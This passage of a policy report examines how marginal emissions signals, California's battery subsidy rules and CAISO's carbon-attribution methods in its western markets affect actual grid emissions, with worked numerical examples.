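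Whether shifting demand to low-price hours lowers emissions depends on the grid. In *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling* (Mazumder and Sang, 2026), the low-price hours on a 2,000-point test grid were typically those with high renewable output. *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026) modelled the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the West. Flexibility cut costs in all three regions. It helped both renewable plants and plants that run around the clock, and the effect on emissions depended on which gained more. A law that requires flexible demand without mentioning emissions could therefore raise them.

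### Objections to marginal signals

A marginal rate can only be estimated, because the grid runs one dispatch each hour and nobody can observe the same hour with one megawatt-hour less demand. Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal* gives an example from PJM's region in early January 2024, when WattTime's marginal rate was lowest just as renewable output was lowest. Electricity Maps sells a competing signal, and the pattern isn't necessarily an error. In the day hour of the two-plant example, there is no wind and the marginal rate is only 0.4 t/MWh, because coal is already at full output. But the pattern doesn't confirm WattTime's figure, and a user without a dispatch model has little way to check it.

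The replies to this are only partly satisfactory. An operator can calculate the rate with the model it uses, as PJM does, which removes much of the guesswork about fuels and line limits. Cote and Sun's result of 86% to 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rates and the outcome came from the same model. The test shows that a rate calculated for one megawatt-hour still works for a few hundred, but not that the model resembles the real grid.

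Another objection is that hourly marginal rates treat the set of power plants as fixed. If cars charge at night for ten years, night-time prices rise and developers may build more wind farms. Suppose new wind farms eventually supplied 70% of the extra night demand and coal supplied the rest. The night rate would fall from 1.0 to 0.3 t/MWh, and if the day rate stayed at 0.4, shifting charging from day to night would now cut emissions. Chen and colleagues cite modelling in which hourly marginal rates did worse than average rates over several years for this reason. In their own simulation, following prices raised wind farms' revenue by 0.8% and solar farms' by 1.2%, relative to the average electricity price, which would encourage developers to build more of both.

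A device scheduling tonight's charging should use the hourly emissions rate, because a wind farm that nobody has built can't supply power tonight. A regulator deciding whether to start a ten-year charging program should also estimate what the program would cause developers to build. A long-run rate includes those effects, but it depends on forecasts of construction, fuel prices and policy, and a company with an interest in the result could choose favorable forecasts.

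The most important objection for a mandate is that the marginal rate changes when many devices respond to it. Suppose the wind farms in the example can produce 500 MW on a windy night. Demand is 450 MW, so 50 MW goes unused and the marginal rate is zero. Going by the signal, moving 100 MWh of charging from day to night would save 40 t. But wind can supply only half of the charging, and coal supplies the other 50 MWh and emits 50 t. Total emissions rise by 10 t, although each owner followed a correct signal. Moving only 50 MWh would have saved 20 t.

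Cote and Sun found a milder version of this when they added a constant 200 MW load at random points and hours. Emissions rose 14% more than the marginal rates predicted. When they added 200 MW of clean generation, emissions fell 7% less than predicted. Storage also narrows the differences in marginal rates that a signal depends on. In Sun and Cote's Texas model, adding the batteries that existed in 2024 smoothed these rates across the day. Chen and colleagues leave open what would happen if several gigawatts followed one signal.

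Updating signals frequently and sending different signals to different devices both help, but both rely on predicting how everyone will respond. An aggregator could instead offer its flexible load to the market operator, whose software would choose how much load to move and which plants respond. But software that minimizes only cost would move all 100 MWh in the example, because coal power at night ($25) is cheaper than gas power by day ($40). To prevent the extra emissions, the software would need to include a carbon price above $25 a tonne.

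A carbon price in dispatch also changes the marginal emission rates. At $30 a tonne, gas runs before coal in the original night and day hours. At night, gas supplies the 150 MW that wind does not, so the marginal rate is 0.4 t/MWh and the price is $52. By day, as in the earlier carbon-price example, coal is the marginal plant, so the rate is 1.0 t/MWh and the price is $55. Moving a megawatt-hour from day to night now cuts emissions by 0.6 t instead of raising them by that amount, and a charger that responds only to price saves $3 by doing so. A controller still using the old marginal rates would have the wrong rate for both hours, even though the weather, demand and plants are the same as before.

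## California's battery programme: a mandate, a failed proxy and its repair

California uses a marginal emissions signal to help set how much subsidy some batteries earn. The state adopted the signal in 2019, after subsidized batteries had raised the grid's emissions for years under a simpler test.

The subsidies come from the Self-Generation Incentive Program, which began in 2001 and pays part of the cost of generators and batteries at a customer's own site. Electricity customers have funded most of it through their bills. A 2009 state law limited the money to technologies that reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In 2011 the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, opened the program to standalone batteries, so it needed a way to tell whether a battery reduces emissions.

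### The efficiency test

From 2012 the commission used round-trip efficiency as a proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure than the real aim. In 2015 it set the standard at an average of 66.5% over ten years. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Self-Generation Incentive Program Greenhouse Gas Staff Proposal* (2018), the test was based on the assumption that electricity tariffs would lead owners to charge their batteries when grid emissions were low and discharge them when emissions were high.

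Without that assumption, efficiency says little about emissions. Charging makes the marginal plant generate more, and discharging lets it generate less, so for each kilowatt-hour charged:

change in emissions = marginal rate when charging − efficiency × marginal rate when discharging

The battery cuts emissions only if its efficiency times the emissions rate when it discharges exceeds the emissions rate when it charges. The table applies this formula to four invented cases.

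| Efficiency | Rate when charging (kg/kWh) | Rate when discharging (kg/kWh) | Change per kWh charged (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.018 |
| 66.5% | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.101 |
| 66.5% | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.299 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.070 |

If the grid's emission rate is 0.40 when a battery charges and 0.45 when it discharges, the battery needs an efficiency of about 89% to break even, so one that comfortably passes the test can still add emissions. A battery that barely passes reduces emissions if it charges on solar power that would otherwise be wasted. Higher efficiency always helps for a given pair of charging and discharging hours, but the choice of hours can matter more.

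A battery's measured efficiency over a year also depends on how its owner uses it. The electronics draw power even when the battery is idle, so the less it runs, the lower its efficiency. The *SGIP GHG Signal Working Group Final Report* (2018), by AESC, the consultancy that led the search for a better test, describes yearly efficiency as correlated with emissions but not a cause of them.

### What the evaluations found

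The programme's evaluators estimated emissions by multiplying metered charging and discharging by marginal emissions rates. Their report on 2014 and 2015 found that batteries added about 74 t of CO2 a year. The commission considered stricter operating rules in 2017 and decided against them. Business batteries added 726 t in 2016 and 1,436 t in 2017, and home batteries added another 116 t in 2017. Some of the growth was probably due to an increase in the number of batteries. The totals are tiny for a state grid, but the law allowed subsidies only for equipment that lowers emissions, and these batteries raised them whatever their efficiency.

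The tariffs caused this. Controllers minimized their owners' bills, as in the Portuguese battery example, and the expensive hours were often not the hours with high emissions. One Californian home tariff had its peak price from 1 to 7 p.m., which includes sunny hours with plenty of solar power. Many businesses also pay a demand charge, based on the highest power they draw in the month. Suppose a business's own demand peaks at 1 p.m., when the marginal emissions rate is 0.20 kg/kWh, and its battery recharges at 7 p.m., when the rate is 0.45. For every 100 kWh charged, an 85% efficient battery adds 45 kg of emissions and avoids 17 kg, so emissions rise by 28 kg while the bill falls.

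In 2017 the evaluators metered 30 home batteries and found an average efficiency of 38%, which suggests that owners kept them mainly for power cuts. When the batteries ran, they tended to discharge while the sun was shining and recharge in the early evening, when demand on the grid peaked. None of the 30 homes had a tariff that varied by time of day, so their owners had no financial reason to do otherwise. On average, each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity added 30 kg of CO2 that year. Most of the batteries still met another of the program's tests, which required at least 52 full cycles a year.

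### Five thousand model runs

In late 2018 a law, SB 700, required the commission to adopt rules ensuring that subsidized batteries reduce emissions. A working group of utilities, battery companies, consumer advocates and non-profits had already spent the first half of that year simulating possible rules. It made more than 5,000 runs with six models, five of which belonged to companies. Some runs minimized only the customer's bill, and others also accounted for a marginal emissions signal.

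The table gives the share of runs in which business batteries with solar panels and 85% efficiency cut emissions. The new tariffs moved peak prices into the evening.

| Tariff | Controller follows the bill only | Controller follows the bill and the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 24% | 82% |
| New | 86% | 100% |

Changing the tariff did about as much as adding the signal. Efficiency had some effect. With old tariffs and the signal, only 49% of the runs with 70% efficient batteries cut emissions. Business batteries without solar panels did badly in every case. Even with new tariffs, the signal and 85% efficiency, only 44% of those runs cut emissions.

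The commission's staff doubted these figures. Each company made its own assumptions about tariffs, battery size and standby losses. Some scenarios had more than 400 runs, but one had only six. In one comparison of home batteries, dropping the requirement for solar panels raised the share of successful runs from 84% to 100%, which is hard to explain physically. The evaluators also simulated 15 homes on a tariff with a 4 to 9 p.m. peak and found that minimizing the bill still raised emissions, probably because the batteries charged in the mid-afternoon, when emissions were already fairly high. The staff therefore wanted checks on actual performance as well as conditions for entry.

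### The 2019 rules

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019) takes full effect for projects that applied from April 2020. It requires a public signal that gives the marginal emissions rate for each region every five minutes. The rate is calculated from the wholesale electricity price by the gas-plant method described earlier, with upper and lower limits on the plant's efficiency. If the price implies no fuel use, the signal is zero.

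The signal is less direct in Los Angeles because the city's utility is outside the state market that supplies the prices. One program administrator had more than 70% of its subsidized battery capacity there. For such areas, the commission allowed the use of the closest representative data, so the Los Angeles signal may not reflect differences between the city's power plants and the state's.

Battery companies wanted the commission to judge them on a forecast. Tesla argued that developers should answer only for information they could reasonably have had. If the forecast emissions rate for the next hour is 0.10 kg/kWh and the actual rate is 0.40, a battery that charges 10 kWh adds 4 kg of emissions instead of the forecast 1 kg. The commission had used an hour-ahead signal in its draft but switched to the real-time one because it measures emissions more accurately, and because two measures could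 show emissions rising and falling for the same battery. One administrator pointed out that most of the zero-emission periods appear only in the five-minute data. However, businesses report charging and discharging in 15-minute intervals, so their data cannot show which five minutes a battery used.

New business batteries receive half the subsidy at the start and the rest over five years. To earn each yearly payment in full, a battery must complete at least 104 cycles and cut emissions by at least 5 kg for each kilowatt-hour of its capacity. If it falls short on emissions, the payment shrinks:

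deduction = $1 × (5 − kg cut per kWh of capacity) × capacity in kWh

A 100 kWh battery that cuts emissions by 4 kg per kWh loses $100, and one that raises them by 5 kg per kWh loses $1,000. The deduction cannot exceed the year's payment. The efficiency standard no longer applies.

The target is modest. A battery that completes exactly 104 full cycles must save about 0.048 kg for each kilowatt-hour it delivers. If it is 85% efficient and discharges when the emission rate is 0.45 kg/kWh, it can do this as long as the average emission rate while it charges is below about 0.34 kg/kWh. If it charges only on surplus solar power, it reaches the target in 12 cycles.

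Home batteries face lighter rules. They must have a single-cycle efficiency of at least 85%, and the home must be on a tariff whose peak starts at 4 p.m. or later. The summer peak price must be at least 1.69 times an off-peak price, the lowest ratio among the tariffs that worked in the modelling. Homes without access to such a tariff can qualify by charging only from their own solar panels or by storing solar power for their own use. Low-income customers may use any discounted time-varying tariff if no qualifying one exists.

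The evaluators check a sample of each developer's batteries every year. A developer whose batteries add emissions over two successive six-month periods cannot apply for new subsidies for at least six months, but no home loses money for adding emissions. The commission dropped a plan to collect data from every home because it would have burdened administrators and excluded low-income households without wireless internet.

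Developers of older business batteries could keep the efficiency standard, move to an approved storage tariff or demand-response program, or cut their fleets' emissions to zero or below. Those who made no choice stayed with the efficiency standard, although the evaluations had shown that it didn't work. The commission was reluctant to change the terms of projects it had already approved.

### The dispute over a zero threshold

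Battery companies, their trade associations and one of the program's administrators wanted a threshold of zero instead of 5 kg. They argued that the law requires a reduction of any size, and that the 5 kg rule would penalize batteries that reduce emissions. They also argued that a higher threshold could discourage customers and slow the growth of the battery market. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that also administers the program, wanted 10 kg, since the modelled batteries had cut 8.1 kg on average. The staff's first proposal had made full payment depend on a cut of 25 kg.

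The commission relied on runs of the working group's public model, in which half of the business batteries cut emissions by at least 5 kg without much loss of bill savings. The target is therefore reachable for many batteries, but the other half could not reach it without losing more of their savings. The earlier result that only 44% of business batteries without solar cut emissions at all, even under the most favorable conditions, also supports the companies' concern about participation.

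Their legal reading is reasonable for a single battery that cuts 1 kg. But a controller that aims for exactly zero will add emissions in any year when forecasts are wrong or equipment underperforms, so a program that must ensure reductions needs a margin. The margin costs little, since a battery that cuts 4 kg a year loses about 3% of its yearly payment. The decision puts the total loss at 7.5% of the subsidy, but the five yearly payments make up only half of the subsidy, so losing 3% of each comes to 1.5%.

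The size of the deduction is more open to dispute. At $1,000 a tonne, it is many times higher than the carbon prices California uses elsewhere, and the companies wanted one of those instead. The staff's estimates imply a yearly payment of about $35 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. A battery that cut no emissions would lose $5 of that at $1,000 a tonne, but only 35 cents at the $69.50 a tonne that the working group had considered, which few owners would notice.

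Even at the higher penalty rate, a battery that breaks the law's condition can keep most of its subsidy. If it raises emissions by 5 kg per kilowatt-hour every year, it loses $10 of each $35 yearly payment. That is about 14% of the whole subsidy, because the penalty doesn't apply to the half paid at the start. The staff's first proposal would have taken half of each yearly payment for any increase below 25 kg and all of it above that.

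The adopted rule also gives no reward for cutting more than 5 kg. In the terms used earlier for dispatch, it is a soft limit with a penalty, not a carbon price. The working group had discussed a "feebate", which would have raised payments for large cuts and lowered them for increases, but did not agree on it.

### Results to 2024

Verdant Associates' *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026) uses metered data from 2,006 home batteries and 1,318 business batteries to compare each site with and without its battery, then scales the results up to all 51,757 batteries. Together the batteries cut emissions by 28,433 t in 2024. Home batteries cut an average of 18.8 kg per kilowatt-hour of capacity and business batteries 9.6 kg, but results varied widely around these averages.

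| Type of battery | Change in emissions in 2024 (kg per kWh of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Home, charging from its own solar panels | −22 |
| Home, with solar panels but charging overnight | +5 |
| Home, without solar panels | +7 |
| Business, with solar panels | −17 |
| Business, without solar panels | −6 |

The method gives a battery no credit for the solar panels, because the owner would probably have installed them anyway. A battery that charges from the owner's panels at noon takes power that would otherwise have gone to the grid, so its charging counts at the grid's marginal rate at noon, which is often low and sometimes zero.

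Before the 2019 decision, the public model predicted that every home battery on a qualifying tariff would cut emissions, by an average of 25 kg with solar panels and 7.67 kg without. The prediction was close for homes with solar panels, but every battery in the 2024 sample from a home without them increased emissions. These batteries discharge only in the expensive evening hours, as the commission intended, but they recharge overnight, when the marginal emissions rate is too close to the evening rate to make up for the energy lost in charging and discharging.

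The tariff condition covers when the peak starts and how much more peak power costs, but does not require the cheapest hours to be the cleanest. At Tesla's request, the commission had approved several electric-car tariffs that met the price ratio. Verdant Associates suggest that low overnight prices on such tariffs explain why some homes with solar panels now charge their batteries at night. This group doubled in a year to about 6% of homes with panels.

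These owners save about $33 a year per kilowatt-hour of capacity, while owners whose batteries also run only in the expensive hours but charge from solar save $21. The groups may differ in other ways, so the $12 gap is only a rough guide to what overnight charging is worth. Even the business deduction would not clearly outweigh that benefit, since a battery that adds 5 kg would lose $10.

Batteries that are rarely used are also a growing problem. The share of solar-paired home batteries that sat idle or were reserved for power cuts rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024. Their standby losses slightly increase emissions, and they provide no benefit to the customers who fund the program.

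The evaluation's table of energy totals shows home batteries delivering only 5,783 MWh in 2024, a figure that needs correcting. If it were right, each kilowatt-hour delivered would have avoided about 3 kg of CO2, several times what a gas plant emits per kilowatt-hour. The figure is probably the total for the sample. Scaled up to all 50,048 home batteries, it becomes about 144,000 MWh, or roughly 40% of capacity a day, which matches the use reported elsewhere in the evaluation. The saving is then about 0.13 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the emissions result is plausible.

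The subsidy is expensive if judged only by the carbon it saves. Battery subsidies have ranged from $180 to $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. At the 2024 rate, a home battery avoids about 188 kg per kilowatt-hour over ten years, so the subsidy costs roughly $950 to $5,300 per tonne avoided. Subtracting the grid costs that the battery saves, about $11 a year per kilowatt-hour, lowers this to $370 to $4,700. The program has other purposes, including backup power for vulnerable households and support for a young industry. Still, given these figures, the commission's 2019 decision against full enforcement for older batteries looks odd. The staff had estimated that it would cost about $250 per tonne avoided, and the commission decided that the benefits did not justify it.

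### Actual and best possible operation

Verdant Associates also simulated how a subset of the batteries would have run in 2024 with perfect knowledge of the year's demand and solar output. It ran the simulation three times, separately minimizing the customer's bill, the grid's costs and emissions. The evaluators treat the results as a guide to the direction of the effects, rather than their exact size. The subset also differs from the whole fleet. For example, its business batteries cut emissions by only 2 kg per kilowatt-hour in actual operation.

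| Operation | Emissions cut, businesses (kg per kWh of capacity) | Emissions cut, homes (kg per kWh of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | about 30 |
| Best for the customer's bill | 31 | 35 |
| Best for the grid's costs | nearly the same as best for emissions | nearly the same as best for emissions |
| Best for emissions | over 100 | 92 |

In California in 2024, minimizing the grid's costs and minimizing emissions led to almost the same charging pattern. The cost-minimizing schedule would have saved the grid $40 per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, while actual schedules saved it $12 for business batteries and $15 for home batteries. Minimizing customers' bills conflicted with both goals. A home battery run in the grid's interest would have saved its owner less than the actual schedule did.

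The bill-minimizing result probably makes the tariffs look better for emissions than they are. The simulation let batteries at sites with solar panels charge only from those panels, which ruled out the overnight charging that some real owners have found profitable. Without that restriction, the schedule with the lowest bill could well have had higher emissions.

Closing some of the gap would cost owners almost nothing. The peak price is the same from 4 to 9 p.m., but emissions are usually highest around 7 or 8 p.m. Most home batteries can run at full power for two or three hours, so one that starts at 4 p.m. is empty by 7. Starting later would save the owner practically the same amount and avoid more emissions. A battery that delivers 8 kWh at a marginal emissions rate of 0.45 instead of 0.35 kg/kWh avoids an extra 0.8 kg that evening. The strict priority order described earlier, which minimizes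 cost and then uses emissions to break ties, had little effect in a wholesale market because ties are rare there. It could work well in a home battery because a flat five-hour peak price creates a tie every evening.

Owners change their batteries' schedules during demand-response events. On days when the state's emergency demand-response programme was activated, members' home batteries discharged about 65% of their capacity, up from about 40% on ordinary days, and sent the surplus to the grid. Since a 2024 decision, new participants in the subsidy programme have had to join a demand-response programme. That gives them a reason to help when electricity supply is tightest, but only on a few days a year.

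### How much the rule explains

The fleet now cuts emissions compared with having no batteries, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 2019 rule, because the batteries might have run the same way without it.

The timing suggests that the rule had only a small effect on home batteries. The home fleet first cut emissions in 2019, by 4 kg per kilowatt-hour, before the rule applied to any project. In 2024, average cuts were similar whatever year the owners received the subsidy, at 18 to 22 kg. If the rule were the main cause, homes that joined after it took effect should have done clearly better than earlier ones, unless publishing each developer's results also improved the older batteries.

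Solar panels are a more likely explanation. About 97% of the home batteries are in homes with solar, and the staff had expected that trend to continue whatever the program required. The most common setting stores surplus solar power and uses it when the home needs it, which moves charging into the cleanest hours without any emissions signal. Federal tax credits may also have helped, because for years an owner could claim one for a battery only if it charged mostly from on-site renewable power. Congress removed that condition in 2022.

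The tariffs changed too, and the utilities had their own reasons to move peak prices into the evening. The 2019 rule made homes choose such a tariff, so some of the results are due to the rule, but how much depends on how many homes would have switched anyway. The target has also become easier to meet as California builds more solar power. More midday hours have a marginal emissions rate near zero, so the same charging pattern avoids more emissions each year. Pacific Gas and Electric predicted this in 2019 and asked for a threshold that rose by 5 kg a year, but the commission kept a fixed one and planned to review it later. The method for calculating the signal changed in February 2022, so part of any trend across that date may come from the measurement.

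The rule more plausibly explains the business results, because businesses lose money when they miss the target. Their emissions cut rose from about 5 kg in 2023 to 10 kg in 2024, and even businesses without solar panels now cut emissions on average, unlike homes without panels. Verdant Associates attribute the improvement to more charging from solar panels, better-timed discharging and newer, longer-lasting batteries at sites such as wastewater plants. The deduction may have encouraged the first two. To measure its effect, evaluators would have to compare batteries under the deduction with older ones that have the same tariff, solar panels and type of site.

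## Harm moved to other places: carbon rules at the edge of a market

California puts a price on carbon, but it buys some of its electricity from neighbors that don't. A single optimizer, run by the market operator CAISO, dispatches plants on both sides of the border. If the carbon rules for imported power are loose, the optimizer can lower the emissions that California counts while total emissions rise.

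### Two states and one optimizer

Suppose states N and C each use 100 MW in a given hour. State N has no carbon price and has 100 MW of hydropower at $20/MWh and 200 MW of coal at $30/MWh. The coal emits 1 tonne (t) of CO2 per MWh. State C charges $40 per tonne of CO2. Its gas plant costs $50/MWh to run and emits 0.4 t/MWh, so its power costs $66/MWh with the carbon charge. If the states don't trade, N uses its hydropower, C uses its gas, and they emit 40 t of CO2 in total.

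Now one optimizer dispatches plants for both states. C charges for the emissions of imported power too, because otherwise its buyers would simply switch from local gas to N's coal. But power from many plants mixes on the grid, and nobody can trace a megawatt-hour from one plant to one customer. The software therefore credits each import to a particular plant, a step called attribution, and adds that plant's carbon cost:

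minimize Σ cᵢpᵢ + 40 × Σ eᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the part of plant i's output that the software credits to C. It cannot exceed the plant's output pᵢ, and the credits must add up to C's 100 MW. All of the gas plant's output counts as serving C.

Crediting coal to C costs $70/MWh, which is more than C's own gas. Crediting hydro to C costs $20/MWh, and coal can then serve N at $30/MWh with no carbon charge, so the optimizer credits the hydro to C.

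| Rule | Hydro | Coal | Gas | Emissions C counts | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 MW for N | 0 | 100 MW for C | 40 t | 40 t |
| Trade, with free choice of credits | 100 MW credited to C | 100 MW for N | 0 | 0 t | 100 t |
| Trade, with a reference run | 100 MW for N | 0 | 100 MW for C | 40 t | 40 t |

C's reported emissions fall from 40 t to zero, but the plants' total emissions rise by 60 t. The hydro plant's output does not change. This is leakage, in which a rise in emissions outside a regulated area offsets a fall inside it. It happens here through secondary dispatch, where an emitting plant runs to replace clean power credited to the regulated area.

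Trade caused the extra 60 t, not the carbon price. If the states traded and neither priced carbon, the optimizer would still run hydro and coal and emit 100 t. C's price didn't prevent the increase, but it made C's own figure look better. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the carbon market of the northeastern states, doesn't charge for imports at all, so under its rule C would get the same dispatch and also count zero.

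### How a reference run repairs the example

The repair takes two runs. In the reference run, the software finds what N would use for itself if it sent nothing to C. The answer is 100 MW of hydro. The market run then covers both states, with one more constraint:

aᵢ ≤ Pᵢ − rᵢ

Pᵢ is the most that plant i offers, and rᵢ is its output in the reference run. The hydro plant offers 100 MW and produced all of it in the reference run, so it has nothing left to credit to C. Coal has 200 MW left, but it costs $70 and C's gas costs $66, so the gas plant runs and emissions return to 40 t.

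The repair raises the cost of the power from $5,000 to $7,000, excluding carbon charges. The extra $2,000 avoids 60 t of emissions at about $33 a tonne, which is less than the $40 that C has decided a tonne is worth.

The constraint limits credits to a plant's spare capacity but still doesn't require the plant to produce more. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2023) reviewed the western version of this design in *Opinion on Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM)*, as members of CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee. They describe a 400 MW gas plant that produces 300 MW in the reference run. The software may credit 100 MW of its output to California even if the plant still produces only 300 MW in the market run. Another plant, possibly a dirtier one, then has to supply that extra 100 MW.

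Owners could exploit this by changing their offers. Bushnell and colleagues describe a hydro owner who offers half of each dam's capacity at a low price and half at a high one. Suppose the owner in the two-state example offers 50 MW at $20 and 50 MW at $35. The reference run uses 50 MW of hydro and 50 MW of coal, so the dam seems to have 50 MW to spare. The market run credits 50 MW of hydro to C, although the dam's output hasn't changed, and coal rises to 100 MW to serve N. C runs only 50 MW of gas. C counts 20 t of emissions, but the total is 120 t, three times as much as with the honest offer.

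The owner also gains. At C's price of $66/MWh, the credited 50 MWh earn $2,300 above their cost of $20/MWh, and half of the water stays in the reservoir. Selling all 100 MWh in N would have earned at most $1,000 above cost. Bushnell and colleagues thought that CAISO's market monitor might be able to detect such offers.

A tighter rule would credit only the increase in a plant's output over the reference run. CAISO rejected this rule because it needs an extra yes-or-no variable for every plant in every hour. Those variables slow the solver and, like the on/off decisions described earlier, can produce prices that don't support the chosen dispatch.

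### The real-time market and its unplanned baseline

CAISO has run a version of this design since 2014 in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, which makes the final adjustments to supply across much of the West, according to *CAISO Greenhouse Gas Market Design and Evolution for Diverse Regional GHG Policy* (Spewak, 2024). Owners of plants outside California can opt in by adding a quantity and a carbon price to their usual energy offer. CAISO's *Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Bidding and Pricing Updates for EDAM* (2026) describes a case where power costs $60/MWh in California and $45 outside, with the $15 gap due to carbon. A credited plant outside California receives the full $60. A gas plant might spend the extra $15 on emission allowances, but a dam needs none and keeps the money.

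The real-time market has no reference run. The limit on credits instead uses each plant's base schedule, the output its area planned before the market ran. Areas report these plans themselves, and CAISO doesn't optimize them. In the market's early years, the software credited California with clean power that base schedules had set aside for customers elsewhere, and dirtier plants served those customers instead. A CAISO analysis from December 2022, which Bushnell and colleagues cite, found that about half of the energy credited to California was already in base schedules.

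That figure doesn't measure leakage. CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Greenhouse Gas Coordination 5-29-2024 Working Group* (2024) explains that CAISO counts every overlap with a base schedule as secondary dispatch, whatever caused it. Suppose N's dam can produce 200 MW and its base schedule is 100 MW for N's own customers. A neighboring state without a carbon price has 100 MW of spare wind at $5. The market sends the wind to N, and the dam's 100 MW go to C in place of gas. Over one hour, the overlap is 100 MWh, but no emitting plant ran more, and emissions fell by 40 t.

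The department therefore argues that an unoptimized baseline is likely to overstate leakage. An optimized baseline would have included the wind transfer, because it was worth making with or without a carbon price. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the overlap was harmless. That would require knowing which plants ran more each time.

California doesn't wait for that answer. In the form that Bushnell and colleagues described in 2023, the state's air regulator estimates the uncounted emissions with a formula:

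uncounted emissions = 0.432 t/MWh × real-time imports − emissions of the credited plants

It then gives the state's electric utilities that many fewer free allowances. In the two-state example with free choice of credits, the formula gives 43.2 t for the hour, less than half of what the coal plant emitted. At $40 a tonne, that is $1,728. In the wind example, the formula also gives 43.2 t, although no emissions went uncounted. The charge keeps California's total allowances closer to its real footprint on average, but it reaches the utilities afterwards and adds nothing to the optimizer's objective, so the coal plant still runs.

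California's ban on such swaps doesn't apply to the optimizer either. Around 2012 the regulator wanted companies to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had not used "any scheme or artifice to claim GHG reductions that are not real". Sellers objected that nobody had defined the offense, and a federal energy commissioner wrote to the governor about it. The regulator then listed practices it would not treat as violations, including short-term dispatch in CAISO's markets. The ban therefore covers a trader who arranges a swap by contract but not software that makes one automatically.

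### The day-ahead market

Most electricity trades well before real time, so CAISO's rules for the day before delivery matter more than its real-time rules. On 1 May 2026 CAISO opened its day-ahead market to other areas, starting with two that belong to the utility PacifiCorp. PacifiCorp West covers parts of Oregon, Washington and northern California, and PacifiCorp East is mainly in Utah, Wyoming and Idaho. The new market replaces self-reported base schedules with a reference run called the GHG reference pass.

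The reference pass allows no net imports into the priced area, except from plants under contract to the area's utilities. The proposal that Bushnell and colleagues reviewed exempted only plants with capacity contracts, which guarantee that a plant will be available at peak times. They urged a wider exemption because a wind farm can supply plenty of clean energy under contract even if little of its capacity can be relied on then.

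The exemption reopens part of the gap. If C's utility had a contract for N's dam, the reference run would leave the dam out and serve N with coal. The market run could then credit all the hydro to C, and emissions would be 100 t again. Crediting C is fair if its customers paid for a new plant, since the clean power wouldn't exist otherwise. If they bought the output of an old dam, the contract only changed who gets the credit.

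CAISO also proposed a limit on each area's credited exports. An early version capped them at the area's exports in the reference pass, on the assumption that anything above that was secondary dispatch. Bushnell and colleagues strongly opposed the cap because an area may export more when its plants really produce more. In some simple cases they simulated, the cap raised both fuel costs and emissions. The final proposal limited credits to the increase in an area's exports over the reference pass.

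Their broader objection was that the reference pass assigns cheap clean power to states without a carbon price first. If heavy rain leaves a dam with unexpected surplus water, the reference pass will probably assign the extra power to one of those states, and California can't claim it even though nobody had planned to use it. Bushnell and colleagues warned that limits of this kind could make the market less efficient and might or might not deter swaps of clean power for dirty power. They also expected the practical effect to be small, because most owners of cheap clean plants outside California already chose not to offer them for credit.

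### Three counterfactuals and who gains from each

A reference run is a counterfactual whose result depends on which areas may trade with each other. For example, suppose N now has 200 MW of hydro and no coal, and the 200 MW coal plant is in a third state, M. M uses 100 MW and, like N, has no carbon price. C is unchanged.

CAISO's approved method optimizes all the unpriced states together. The generating company Vistra and others proposed optimizing each area alone. Vistra (2024) warned that a poor reference run could misidentify the surplus available to a priced state. CAISO later raised a third option, optimizing the whole market, including the priced states, without carbon costs.

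| Reference run | Hydro left to credit to C | Plants that run | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unpriced state alone (Vistra) | 100 MW | 200 MW hydro, 100 MW coal | 100 t |
| Unpriced states together (CAISO) | None | 200 MW hydro, 100 MW gas | 40 t |
| All states, no carbon costs | None, but 100 MW of imports need no credit | 200 MW hydro, 100 MW coal | 100 t |

Under Vistra's method, the dam has 100 MW to spare after serving N, so C gets it without a carbon charge and M burns coal. Under CAISO's method, the reference run sends the spare hydro to M, which saves M $10/MWh, and C has to run gas at $66. CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Greenhouse Gas Coordination 11-12-2024 Working Group Meeting* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which the approved method should produce less secondary dispatch than Vistra's but may cost customers in priced states more. The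 department considers a baseline that includes transfers generally more accurate, since neighboring states would trade with each other anyway.

The third method takes the 100 MW that C would import in a market without carbon costs as a baseline, and the software doesn't assign those imports to any plant. According to CAISO's *Presentation Greenhouse Gas Coordination Working Group Feb 21 2025* (2025), C's customers could pay for the carbon from these imports afterwards, at the average emissions rate of the outside plants in the reference run. In the example that rate is 0.33 t/MWh, so the charge is about $13/MWh. CAISO expects this method to be the cheapest for customers in priced states. The market monitor replied that the average carbon cost could exceed the marginal cost if the reference run uses many high-emitting plants.

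It also raised a practical problem. Plants in a state with a carbon price include their carbon cost in a single offer, so the software receives only C's $66 offer for gas, not its true cost of $50. If M's coal cost $55 instead of $30, a real market without carbon costs would run the gas, but a reference run that used the offers as submitted would run the coal.

The monitor says that the third method may reduce estimated secondary dispatch because it leaves fewer plants to credit. In the example, the estimate would be zero because the coal plant's output is already in the baseline, but the plant would run just as much as under Vistra's method. A regulator who compared only leakage estimates would rate this outcome as highly as CAISO's, even though emissions are 60 t lower under CAISO's method.

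A baseline without carbon costs shows what C's carbon price changed, which is nothing in this example, while a baseline without exports to C shows what C's imports caused. A state that promises to count the emissions of the power it uses should care about its imports, so the approved method fits the mandate better. But the state's customers pay for that choice, and the monitor rightly asked CAISO to put the trade-off to the states' air regulators instead of settling it as a detail of the software.

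### The first three months

Results from the new market cover only May to July 2026. In the *Department of Market Monitoring report*, Hildebrandt (2026) found that most of the day-ahead energy credited to California came from gas plants in PacifiCorp East. Credits and their price were lower around midday, when California has plenty of its own solar power.

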